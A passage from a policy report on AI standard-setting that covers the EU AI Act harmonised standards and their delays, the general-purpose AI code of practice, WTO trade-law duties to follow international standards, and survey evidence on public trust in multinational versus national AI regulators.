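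Finally, supporters can appeal to democratic accountability. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves and shouldn't repeat that mistake with AI. Voters can remove a senator who gets this wrong, but they can't remove SC 42's delegates or the future head of SAFA. Voters also seem to care about the issue, since Lau and colleagues report that more than half of those in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

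This argument works well for the state laws, which legislators debated and passed in public, but badly for the secret testing framework, because voters can't judge a policy they aren't allowed to read. It also hardly applies to China, where voters can't remove the government.

### The costs for everyone else

Foreigners have no vote on any of these national standards, even if they depend on the models. If a bank in India uses an American model, the NSA's decisions about that model affect the bank, but neither the bank nor the Indian government has a formal say in them. At ISO and IEC, India's national body would at least have a vote.

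Secrecy makes this worse, because foreign critics of the framework mostly have to rely on leaks, while American critics can lobby Congress, which can demand documents from the administration. FAS also found no public criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", a status that gives organisations such as infrastructure companies early access to the most capable models to strengthen their defences. A foreign electricity company can't tell whether it could qualify, even though attackers might eventually use the same models against it.

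Other countries may also find out about problems late. The clearest example is Australia, which waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach. The accord's four layers wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar delay. They send information about failures to the company's own staff, auditors and board, but they don't require the company to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into one of that government's systems.

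Foreigners can even lose access to a model altogether. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls around 1 July, after a standoff that affected the politics of AI around the world, according to Lau and colleagues. A government that thinks a model is dangerous has good reason to restrict it, and an international standard wouldn't stop it from doing so. But if other countries had agreed on how to test for the danger, they could at least have judged whether the restriction was justified.

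## How is Europe turning multinational standards into binding AI rules?

The European Union falls between an international committee and a national government, because many countries help write its AI standards but a single body of law gives them force. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

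### From request to legal effect

The AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly left such details to standards.

The process starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. They can refuse such requests, but they accepted this one. Their joint committee, JTC 21, then drafts the texts in working groups, much as SC 42 does. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They don't vote or draft, but they explain the law to the experts and warn them when a text starts to depart from it.

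A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The committee then normally revises the text and puts it to a second, formal vote. The Commission checks the adopted standard against the law, using an annex that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

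After that, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company can still comply in its own way, but *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the company must then defend its approach line by line. Few companies would choose to do that, so these voluntary standards are close to binding in practice.

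The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. People therefore have a much stronger claim to read a harmonised standard than an ordinary ISO one. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

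### Who votes?

ISO gives every country an equal vote, while CEN and CENELEC weight their formal votes, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. Both organisations also have members from outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Turkey, whose experts can help draft the AI standards.

These countries can't make the final decisions, however. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can accept a Commission request, approve the projects it calls for or adopt the finished standards. BSI can therefore argue for a clause in an AI Act standard but can't vote to adopt it. American and Chinese companies can take part through their European offices, but their governments have no vote.

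This restriction is reasonable for standards with legal effect in the EU. But it means the AI Act standards are multinational only from a European point of view. A Brazilian company that wants to sell a hiring tool in France has about as much formal say in them as in an American standard.

### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to slides on the website of the Council of the EU. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and asked for standards in ten areas by 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, which seems more realistic, but even by then JTC 21 had only one of the main standards ready.

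In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that if a draft passes its enquiry, they can publish it without the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an "exceptional and temporary measure". The measure covers six of the most delayed drafts, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

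ISO skips its final vote only if the text needs no technical changes. Under the European shortcut, a country could point out a real mistake during the enquiry and the standard could be published uncorrected. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, so its review matters more than usual. To prepare, it had about a dozen officials review all the drafts in February 2025.

The table shows when four of the main drafts reached their enquiry. The planned dates come from iTeh Standards' online catalogue entries for *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The date for risk management comes from the cover of the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

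| Draft | Subject | Planned enquiry | Actual enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Not listed | May 2026 |

Three more drafts, on accuracy and robustness, bias, and the quality of datasets, had not reached their enquiry in early 2026.

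The first standard completed was on quality management. It covers how a company governs, documents and controls its AI systems from design to retirement. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

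A company that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The presumption doesn't cover the articles on risk, data or accuracy. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore use the standard to show that it has a proper procedure for testing the tool, but not that the tool is accurate enough.

### The rules wait for the standards

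Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

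Legislators chose fixed dates, so another delay to the standards won't automatically postpone the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. That's sensible advice, although the EU has now shown it will move the dates if the standards are late enough.

The postponement may also matter for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use are treated more strictly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. AI companies update their products often, so many would lose the exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives them a reason to release systems just before the deadline and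 then avoid major changes, including some that would make the systems safer.

### Why were the standards late?

The Commission's explanation is that the subject is complex and new. Bisconti and Galisai give good reasons to believe this. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories can run the same test correctly and get different results. A small change in the data can greatly reduce performance. Companies also keep updating their models, so a standard has to specify which changes require a new assessment.

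These problems probably explain much of the delay to the standards on accuracy and robustness. They explain the delay to the logging draft less well, because it reached its enquiry 15 months late even though software engineers have kept logs for decades.

The standards were late partly because the law kept changing. The Commission sent its first request more than a year before the AI Act came into force, so JTC 21 began by writing standards for a proposal. The Commission then had to revise its detailed requirements to match the final text. Starting early was still reasonable, since waiting for the final Act would probably have delayed the standards further.

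The original deadline was also unrealistic. The EU had planned its law around JTC 21 covering ten areas in 23 months, a speed that consensus committees rarely achieve. EN 18286 alone came out 38 months after the first request. ISO/IEC 42001, its closest international equivalent, had taken just as long, so JTC 21 wasn't unusually slow by that measure.

The other causes would have produced a long delay even if companies had not stalled. Suspicion of stalling is natural, since companies stood to gain from a postponement and hold many of the seats on JTC 21. Besides the late standards, the 2026 regulation cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

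The delay hasn't made the standards more up to date. Nannini and colleagues point out that the January 2026 drafts didn't reflect detailed surveys of attacks on AI agents, which were published after the main drafting of the cybersecurity standard. JTC 21 could add this material, but under the October shortcut the addition might have to wait for the second edition.

### Two meanings of risk

The Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base the AI Act standards on ISO or IEC texts unless they could make those texts compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and approach. European and international committees often share texts under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation deal. The Commission's condition also covered the standards SC 42 had already published on risk management and AI management systems, even though adopting them might have saved time.

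The main difficulty is that ISO and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are usually the objectives of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

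Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen applications for 100 jobs. Among the applicants are 1,000 well-qualified women and 1,000 equally qualified men. The tool wrongly rejects 30% of these women and 10% of these men:

| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Men | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

If the company's objective is to fill its vacancies with good people, the tool poses little risk, because the company still has 1,600 qualified applicants for 100 jobs. Suppose it puts the chance of being sued at 2% and the cost at €1 million. The expected loss is €20,000. If fixing the tool would cost €50,000, the company could decide to accept the risk or insure against it.

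Under the Act's definition, the harm falls on the applicants. Three times as many qualified women as men lose a fair chance at a job, and this is almost certain to happen every time the company uses the tool. Insurance protects only the company, so it doesn't reduce the risk.

In practice, the two approaches differ less than these definitions suggest. A conscientious company might reach the same decision under either, because it can make fair treatment one of its objectives and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider how its systems affect individuals. But the EU was writing a law, which also has to work when a company cares little about the applicants it rejects.

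JTC 21 still uses international work where it fits. Its programme includes joint ISO/IEC drafts on logging and on evaluating systems that process language, and the Commission wants it to use international terminology as far as possible. But JTC 21 wrote the quality management standard itself. Smith calls this text "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* and notes that it overtook the international logging draft before reaching its enquiry.

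Europe's own definition of risk doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria where possible, but its instructions let companies choose and declare their own accuracy measures and levels. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can't set one threshold for every industry, because an error rate that is acceptable for moderating social media posts could be far too high for medical diagnosis. They suggest adding separate standards for each sector. That would probably work better, but it would mean many more projects for a committee that is already late.

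### A faster route for the most capable models

None of the ten areas in the Commission's request deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU used a code of practice for these models instead. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and they consulted around 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. It was two months late, but the work took just over nine months, about a quarter of the time EN 18286 needed.

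Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter names four severe risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must test for these risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These requirements fill several of the gaps in SC 42's programme, although each developer still sets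 its own risk limits.

The code also requires developers to assign people to oversee risks, to own them, to support and monitor the work, and to provide assurance that it is effective. Developers must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is devoted to interpreting this one commitment. Some of the work that a slower committee might have done before the code was published was therefore done afterwards.

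The code was quicker mainly because the chairs could read the comments and decide what to write, without needing national standards bodies to vote on the text. Roberts and Ziosi recommended a similar process for frontier AI. Marta Ziosi was one of the code's vice-chairs, so the study and the code aren't entirely independent evidence for this approach.

In exchange for this speed, the code has less legal weight. The Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission judges it adequate. Those that don't sign have to show they comply another way, so Meta's refusal didn't exempt it from the law. Demonstrating compliance has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

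### If the committee doesn't deliver

The Commission also has a fallback for the high-risk rules. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it can write "common specifications" itself if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, such as ones that don't sufficiently protect fundamental rights. It can do this only if it hasn't already cited a suitable standard and doesn't expect to within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the text.

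Following a common specification gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. But a specification is harder to ignore than a standard, because companies that don't follow it must show that their own solution is at least as good. The Commission must withdraw the specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

JTC 21's missed deadlines gave the Commission a decent argument for using this power, but the EU postponed the rules instead. The 2026 regulation lists common specifications among the things that were late. If the Commission had written them, it would have faced the same technical problems as JTC 21 with far fewer experts. Its officials' draft would also have replaced a text that many countries had negotiated, although the member states would still have had a vote.

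The Commission could face this choice again in 2027, because its current request expires on 28 February, about nine months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the main drafts are still unfinished then, it will have to extend the request, write specifications quickly or let the rules begin without a full set of standards. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

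## When does trade law oblige a country to follow an international standard?

WTO law generally requires a country that regulates a product to base its rules on any relevant international standard, unless that standard wouldn't achieve the country's aim. This limits how freely a government can set aside international standards, as the European Commission did when it told its standards committee to avoid ISO texts that didn't fit the AI Act. But the duty may not cover AI models that companies offer over the internet, and it is harder to enforce because the WTO's appeals court no longer works.

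### The duty, the exception and the presumption

The duty comes from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which took effect when the WTO was established on 1 January 1995. According to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), the agreement is meant to stop regulations, standards, testing and certification from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade.

Suppose ISO and IEC published a method for testing AI software that reads X-rays. Under Article 2.4, a country that required such software to pass a test would have to use the method, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis for" its rules. The obligation would apply even if the method were still unfinished but close to completion. The country could depart from the method if it were "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as protecting patients. Even a method that achieved the objective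 could be inappropriate if it were a poor fit.

Countries that follow international standards get some legal protection. Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard and pursues an objective named in the agreement: national security, preventing deception, or protecting health, safety or the environment. Another country can still try to prove otherwise.

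This protection is fairly narrow. In a dispute over Australia's plain cigarette packaging, a WTO panel decided that to qualify for it, a regulation must match the standard more closely than Article 2.4 requires (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). The country claiming the presumption must also prove that its regulation qualifies. Fundamental rights aren't among the named objectives, so the presumption could cover at most part of the EU's AI Act.

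The duty also constrains a government only as much as the standard does. Singapore's proposed standard on testing generative AI deliberately leaves out numbers, so a country could follow it and still set any pass mark.

### Which standards count as international?

The TBT Agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO's TBT Committee, to which every member belongs, agreed on six principles for writing international standards:

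- **Transparency:** outsiders can see what a body is working on and have time to comment.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** everyone has a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards meet real regulatory and market needs.
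- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- **Development dimension:** bodies help developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016) argues that, under these principles, whether a standard is international depends on how it was developed, not on which body published it. The article appeared on the website of ASTM, an American standards organisation that would benefit from this reading, but the argument is sound. ISO therefore has no monopoly on international standards. Two bodies could publish international standards on the same AI question, and governments could choose the one they preferred.

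SC 42 clearly passes the formal test of openness, even though poorer countries take little part in its work. A country that couldn't afford to send experts would probably struggle to make a legal case that SC 42 isn't open, because the WTO's judges have concentrated on the rules for joining a body.

### Europe's sardines

In 2001 Peru challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of preserved fish, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported a different species. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, had a standard that allowed 20 other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

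Europe replied that only standards adopted by consensus count. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, rejected this in 2002. The TBT Agreement's definition of a standard omits the mention of consensus in ISO and IEC's definition, and the judges concluded that the negotiators had left it out on purpose. They added that they weren't advising standards bodies to abandon consensus. In any case, nobody had shown that the sardine standard lacked consensus.

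Europe also argued that a regulation needs only a "rational relationship" to the standard. The WTO Appellate Body required a much closer relationship and held that a regulation can't be based on a standard it contradicts. A government can't follow only the relevant parts it likes. This applies even to regulations older than the WTO, as Europe's was.

Europe did win the important point that the complaining country has to prove the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the other country's aims. Peru met this burden because the evidence didn't establish that most European consumers thought "sardines" meant only *Sardina pilchardus*. In 2003 Europe changed its rule to let other species be sold under that name together with their scientific name.

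This burden of proof would make it hard to challenge the AI Act. If China complained that the EU should have used ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, China would have to show that the guidance could protect people's health, safety and rights as well as the EU wants. The EU would probably win, because the guidance lets a company judge risk against its own objectives.

### Dolphin-safe tuna and a club of allies

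The second ruling matters more for proposals to let a group of allied countries set AI standards. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some fishing crews surround the dolphins with nets to catch the tuna. The United States didn't allow tuna caught this way there to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico wanted the United States to accept the looser standard of the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which allowed the method if no dolphins were killed or seriously injured.

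In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that the AIDCP standard wasn't international, because a country could join the AIDCP only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the judges said this would be true only if any WTO member that expressed interest automatically received an invitation. This test is demanding, but the ruling was generous in other ways. *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary, points out that an organization can count as a standardizing body even if it has written only one standard and mainly does other things.

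A body that admitted only allies would fail as well, even if it had excellent experts and its members agreed on everything. This would have several consequences:

- Countries outside the group would have no duty under Article 2.4 to use its standards.
- Members could write the standards into their own laws, but they wouldn't get the presumption and would have to defend each law on its merits.
- If ISO and IEC had a standard on the same subject, the allies would still have to use it unless it was ineffective or inappropriate. After the sardines ruling, it wouldn't matter if they had voted against it.

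A country's rules could also be challenged as discriminatory. The United States won the argument about the AIDCP but lost part of the case because the judges found that its labelling rules treated Mexican tuna less favourably. A rule that allowed only models tested by an allied laboratory onto the market would be open to the same complaint.

The allies could solve the problem by admitting any WTO member that asked, but China could then join, and they might have formed the group to exclude it. A more realistic option would be to write the text among themselves and then submit it to ISO and IEC, where every national body could vote on whether to adopt it.

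The law therefore gives some support to the idea that multinational standards deserve more trust, since the judges said that a body's work is more likely to count as "recognised" if many countries take part. But it mostly favours bodies that are open to countries that want to join. *Entangled Legalities Beyond the State* finds a similar pattern across WTO rulings, which repeatedly stress multilateralism, inclusiveness and consensus when they deal with norms from outside the WTO. None of these criteria measures the quality of the standard itself.

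### What legal force did to Codex

Codex food standards were voluntary, and before 1995 a government could usually ignore one without much consequence. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety then named Codex as the source of international food safety standards. Countries may set stricter standards than Codex's, but they need a scientific justification.

The change soon showed in a dispute over growth hormones for cattle, which the United States allowed and Europe banned. In 1991 Codex declined to adopt limits that would treat small residues of the hormones as safe. Codex voted again in July 1995, six months after the WTO began, and adopted them. In 2012 it voted on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner.

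| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | In favour, excluding abstentions | Leading opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% | European Union |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% | European Union, China, Russia |

A simple majority was enough, so if one supporter of ractopamine had switched sides, the vote would have been tied at 68 and the limits would have failed. Neither text would have come close to passing under ISO's voting rules. Europe's defeat in the 1995 vote probably explains why it argued so hard about consensus in the trade dispute over tinned fish.

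The losing side didn't comply in either case. Europe kept its hormone ban, and in 1998 it lost a WTO case brought by the United States and Canada. The judges accepted that Europe could aim for more protection than the Codex standard offered, but found that it hadn't based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Europe still kept the ban, so the WTO let the United States impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. In a 2009 settlement with the United States, Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

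The European Union, China and Russia also kept their restrictions on ractopamine, despite the two-vote majority for the additive at Codex. Access to a large market mattered more than that vote, even to the side that had won it. In 2019 the meat companies Tyson and JBS said they would stop accepting American pigs raised on ractopamine, largely so that they could sell pork to China.

Codex still adopts most of its standards without a vote, so these cases are exceptions. But they are the most relevant ones for AI safety, because the public cared about the risk and large industries had money at stake. If international AI standards gained similar legal force, governments that now accept vague texts without objection might start to contest them. Europe gave way on the name of a fish but not on hormones in beef, and a government whose voters feared a particular AI system would probably refuse to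 give way too.

### Is an AI model a product?

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. AI software inside a car or a medical scanner is part of a product, so the agreement clearly applies to rules about it. A chatbot that people use through a website looks much more like a service. A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether a purely digital product is a good.

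In practice, governments now rarely dispute that the TBT Agreement covers their digital measures. The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act under the agreement in November 2021, even though the draft also covered AI that isn't built into any physical product. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, studied 47 complaints about digital measures at the TBT Committee. Governments responding to complaints used to object sometimes that a measure fell outside the agreement. South Korea, for instance, once said that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the services agreement. Lachmann finds that such objections have become rare, and the EU didn't raise one about the AI Act. This practice doesn't settle the law, because any government could change its position if it faced a formal case. China, for example, once said it had notified a regulation only as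 a gesture of goodwill.

If a model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead, and its duty is much weaker. Judges must take account of international standards when they assess whether a country's technical standards or licensing rules undermine its commitments, but the country doesn't have to base its rules on them. This provision covers only the sectors that the country has agreed to open, and most countries listed those sectors in the 1990s, long before anyone sold access to a language model. Under GATS, too, only standards from bodies open to all WTO members count, so a club of allies would gain nothing by calling its models services.

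Rules for frontier models may therefore fall mostly under the weaker agreement. ISO/IEC 42001 raises a similar problem even for goods, because it describes how to run an organisation, while the TBT Agreement covers standards for products and how companies make them.

A government might also avoid the duty by keeping its rules formally voluntary. Article 2.4 applies to mandatory regulations, though under a separate code, standards bodies should also use international standards in their voluntary work. The United States has complained that a supposedly voluntary Chinese standard on vehicle cybersecurity was mandatory in practice. Other countries could make the same complaint about China's recommended standard for chatbots.

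### How far do the security exceptions reach?

India once told the TBT Committee that the agreement did not cover its telecoms rules because they concerned national security. The United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective. A security rule therefore has to meet the same tests as a health rule, including that it not restrict trade more than necessary.

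The WTO's main agreements on goods and services have a stronger exception. They let a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". Lawyers disagree about whether this exception extends to the TBT Agreement, which mentions essential security in its preamble.

The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself when the security exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs. By that reasoning, competition with China over AI would not by itself justify ignoring trade rules, though a crisis such as a series of AI-assisted attacks on power grids might.

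Under the TBT Agreement, no country has to disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If the United States ever made its classified cyber benchmark mandatory, it could probably refuse to show the benchmark to other governments. They would then find it very hard to prove that an international standard would have worked just as well.

### What can a country do about a violation?

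The United States rejected the steel ruling and appealed. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void", as Lachmann puts it, and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

The EU, China and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves, so China could get a final ruling against the AI Act. The United States hasn't joined the arrangement, so neither China nor Europe could be sure of getting a final ruling against it. Even when the system worked, few cases reached a ruling. Lachmann counts 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement, of which only 11 produced findings about it, and none of the digital complaints in the study had become a formal dispute.

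Governments mostly use the TBT Committee instead, where any member can question another's plans. China first raised the draft AI Act there in March 2022. It argued that the definition of an AI system was too broad, and asked the EU to drop a rule that would give regulators access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's, and that regulators would have to give reasons before they could see any code. In later meetings, China also objected to the penalties and the procedures for checking compliance.

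These exchanges don't seem to have changed much. The final Act still has a broad definition, and Lachmann concludes that the EU was willing to explain its law but not to take suggestions. Other digital complaints have gone on for much longer. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's cybersecurity law 26 times, often repeating what they had said at the previous meeting. Lachmann sees some value even in this, since China has to keep justifying itself and can't treat silence as acceptance.

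The committee has also discussed AI more generally, including in a November 2025 session on standards for emerging technologies. All but one of the 47 formal complaints involved China, the EU or the United States, and smaller developing countries hardly took part.

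## Do people and governments trust standards more when many countries set them?

Supporters of international AI standards usually assume that people and governments trust standards more when many countries set them. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a kind of nutrition label for AI systems, with standard measurements of bias, energy use and data sources, and expect it to build public trust. The Future of Humanity Institute expected international standards to help countries trust each other. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither group tested its own.

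A fair test would keep the text of a standard the same and change only who readers think wrote it. Suppose 1,000 hospital managers in Brazil read the same short method for testing medical chatbots. Half, chosen at random, are told that NIST wrote it, and the other half that delegates from 49 countries did. If the second group is clearly more willing to demand the test from suppliers, their belief about who wrote it must be the reason.

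Real standards are harder to compare because membership also changes the text. Suppose the international label wins over an extra 10% of the managers, but the committee had to lower the pass mark to reach agreement, and this puts off 15%. The international standard ends up 5 points behind, so anyone who compared only the finished standards would wrongly conclude that international membership itself reduces trust.

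A standard-setting body might be called "diverse" because it has many members, because it includes rivals, or because its members have equal votes, and each of these could affect trust separately. The EU has 27 members, but they don't include the United States or China. A body with only the United States, China and India would be much smaller, but its members would disagree about more.

The public, companies and governments also show their trust in different ways, so each group needs its own evidence.

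### Why membership could help or hurt

Bias is harder to hide in a large committee. If an American agency wrote a test that American models happened to pass easily, outsiders might never learn why it chose those tasks. In SC 42, Chinese, German and Indian delegates could read the drafts and would have a reason to object. Having a vote also helps officials defend a standard at home. A Kenyan minister, for example, can do this more easily if Kenyan experts had the chance to comment on the standard, even if few did.

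It also matters that no single government can rewrite an international standard. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Foreign companies that had built their procedures around the framework had no say. The American national body could propose similar changes to an ISO standard, but other countries could vote them down.

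On the other hand, a committee may reach agreement by leaving out whatever is controversial, which could lead a careful reader to trust the standard less. It is also hard to say who is responsible when a standard fails, since dozens of national bodies approved it.

Involving rival countries could be a bigger problem. Many Americans would be more suspicious of a cyberattack test if they knew Chinese experts had helped write it, and many Chinese people would feel the same way about American involvement. The political scientist Xiaojun Li similarly argues that the International Court of Justice could seem less legitimate to Americans if a judge from a rival superpower cast the deciding vote against the United States.

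If these arguments are right, an international label should increase trust most among people who would otherwise have to rely on a foreign government, and least among people who already trust their own government.

### What surveys about AI regulators show

The most useful survey comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report the answers of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States. In early 2025 Pew asked them how much they trusted four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". These are the percentages who answered "a lot" or "some", for a selection of countries:

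| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Median of all 25 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

The EU is the only multinational body on the list, and it did much better than the United States or China. This is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because part of the EU's lead comes from its own members, who make up nine of the 25 countries. Among the 15 countries left after excluding those nine and the United States, the EU was ahead of the United States in seven and behind in eight. The medians for these 15 countries still favour the EU, by 53% to 41%, but the averages are almost equal, at 48% and 46%. China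 beat the EU in seven of the 15, including Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil.

Some of the EU's low scores reflect unfamiliarity more than distrust. When asked whether they trusted the EU on AI, 37% of people in Japan and 34% in Argentina weren't sure. Even so, outsiders don't clearly prefer a multinational regulator to a powerful foreign country, and their preference varies with which country it is and who is asked.

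People trusted their own country more than the EU in 15 of the 25 countries and less in seven, though several of these gaps are only a point or two. Trust in the EU was relatively high in some places where people distrust their own government. In Greece, for example, 38% trusted the EU and only 22% trusted their own country. So a multinational body may be most welcome where people have little trust in the national alternative.

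These answers probably reflect general feelings towards governments more than views about AI. In Poland, 61% of people who like the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who don't. In India, only 14% of people had heard a lot about AI, yet 71% had a lot of trust in India to regulate it. Trust in the EU also divides along party lines, even though the EU has many members. Supporters of Germany's AfD, a right-wing populist party, were 35 percentage points less likely than other Germans to trust the EU on AI, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats over trust in the United States was only 18 points.

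In parallel surveys, Americans and Chinese people both trusted their own government most and the rival government least (Li, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, 2026). The EU ranked in between, which might make it an acceptable compromise. Technology companies and research institutes also ranked in between, so people don't seem to give the EU special credit for having many members.

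An even larger survey points to demand for international rules. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. IT-Online reports that 70% thought AI needed regulation, only 43% considered existing laws adequate, and there was clear demand for international law. However, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* notes that majorities in almost all countries endorsed every form of regulation. People who want international rules may want national ones just as much, so the survey isn't evidence that they prefer international rules.

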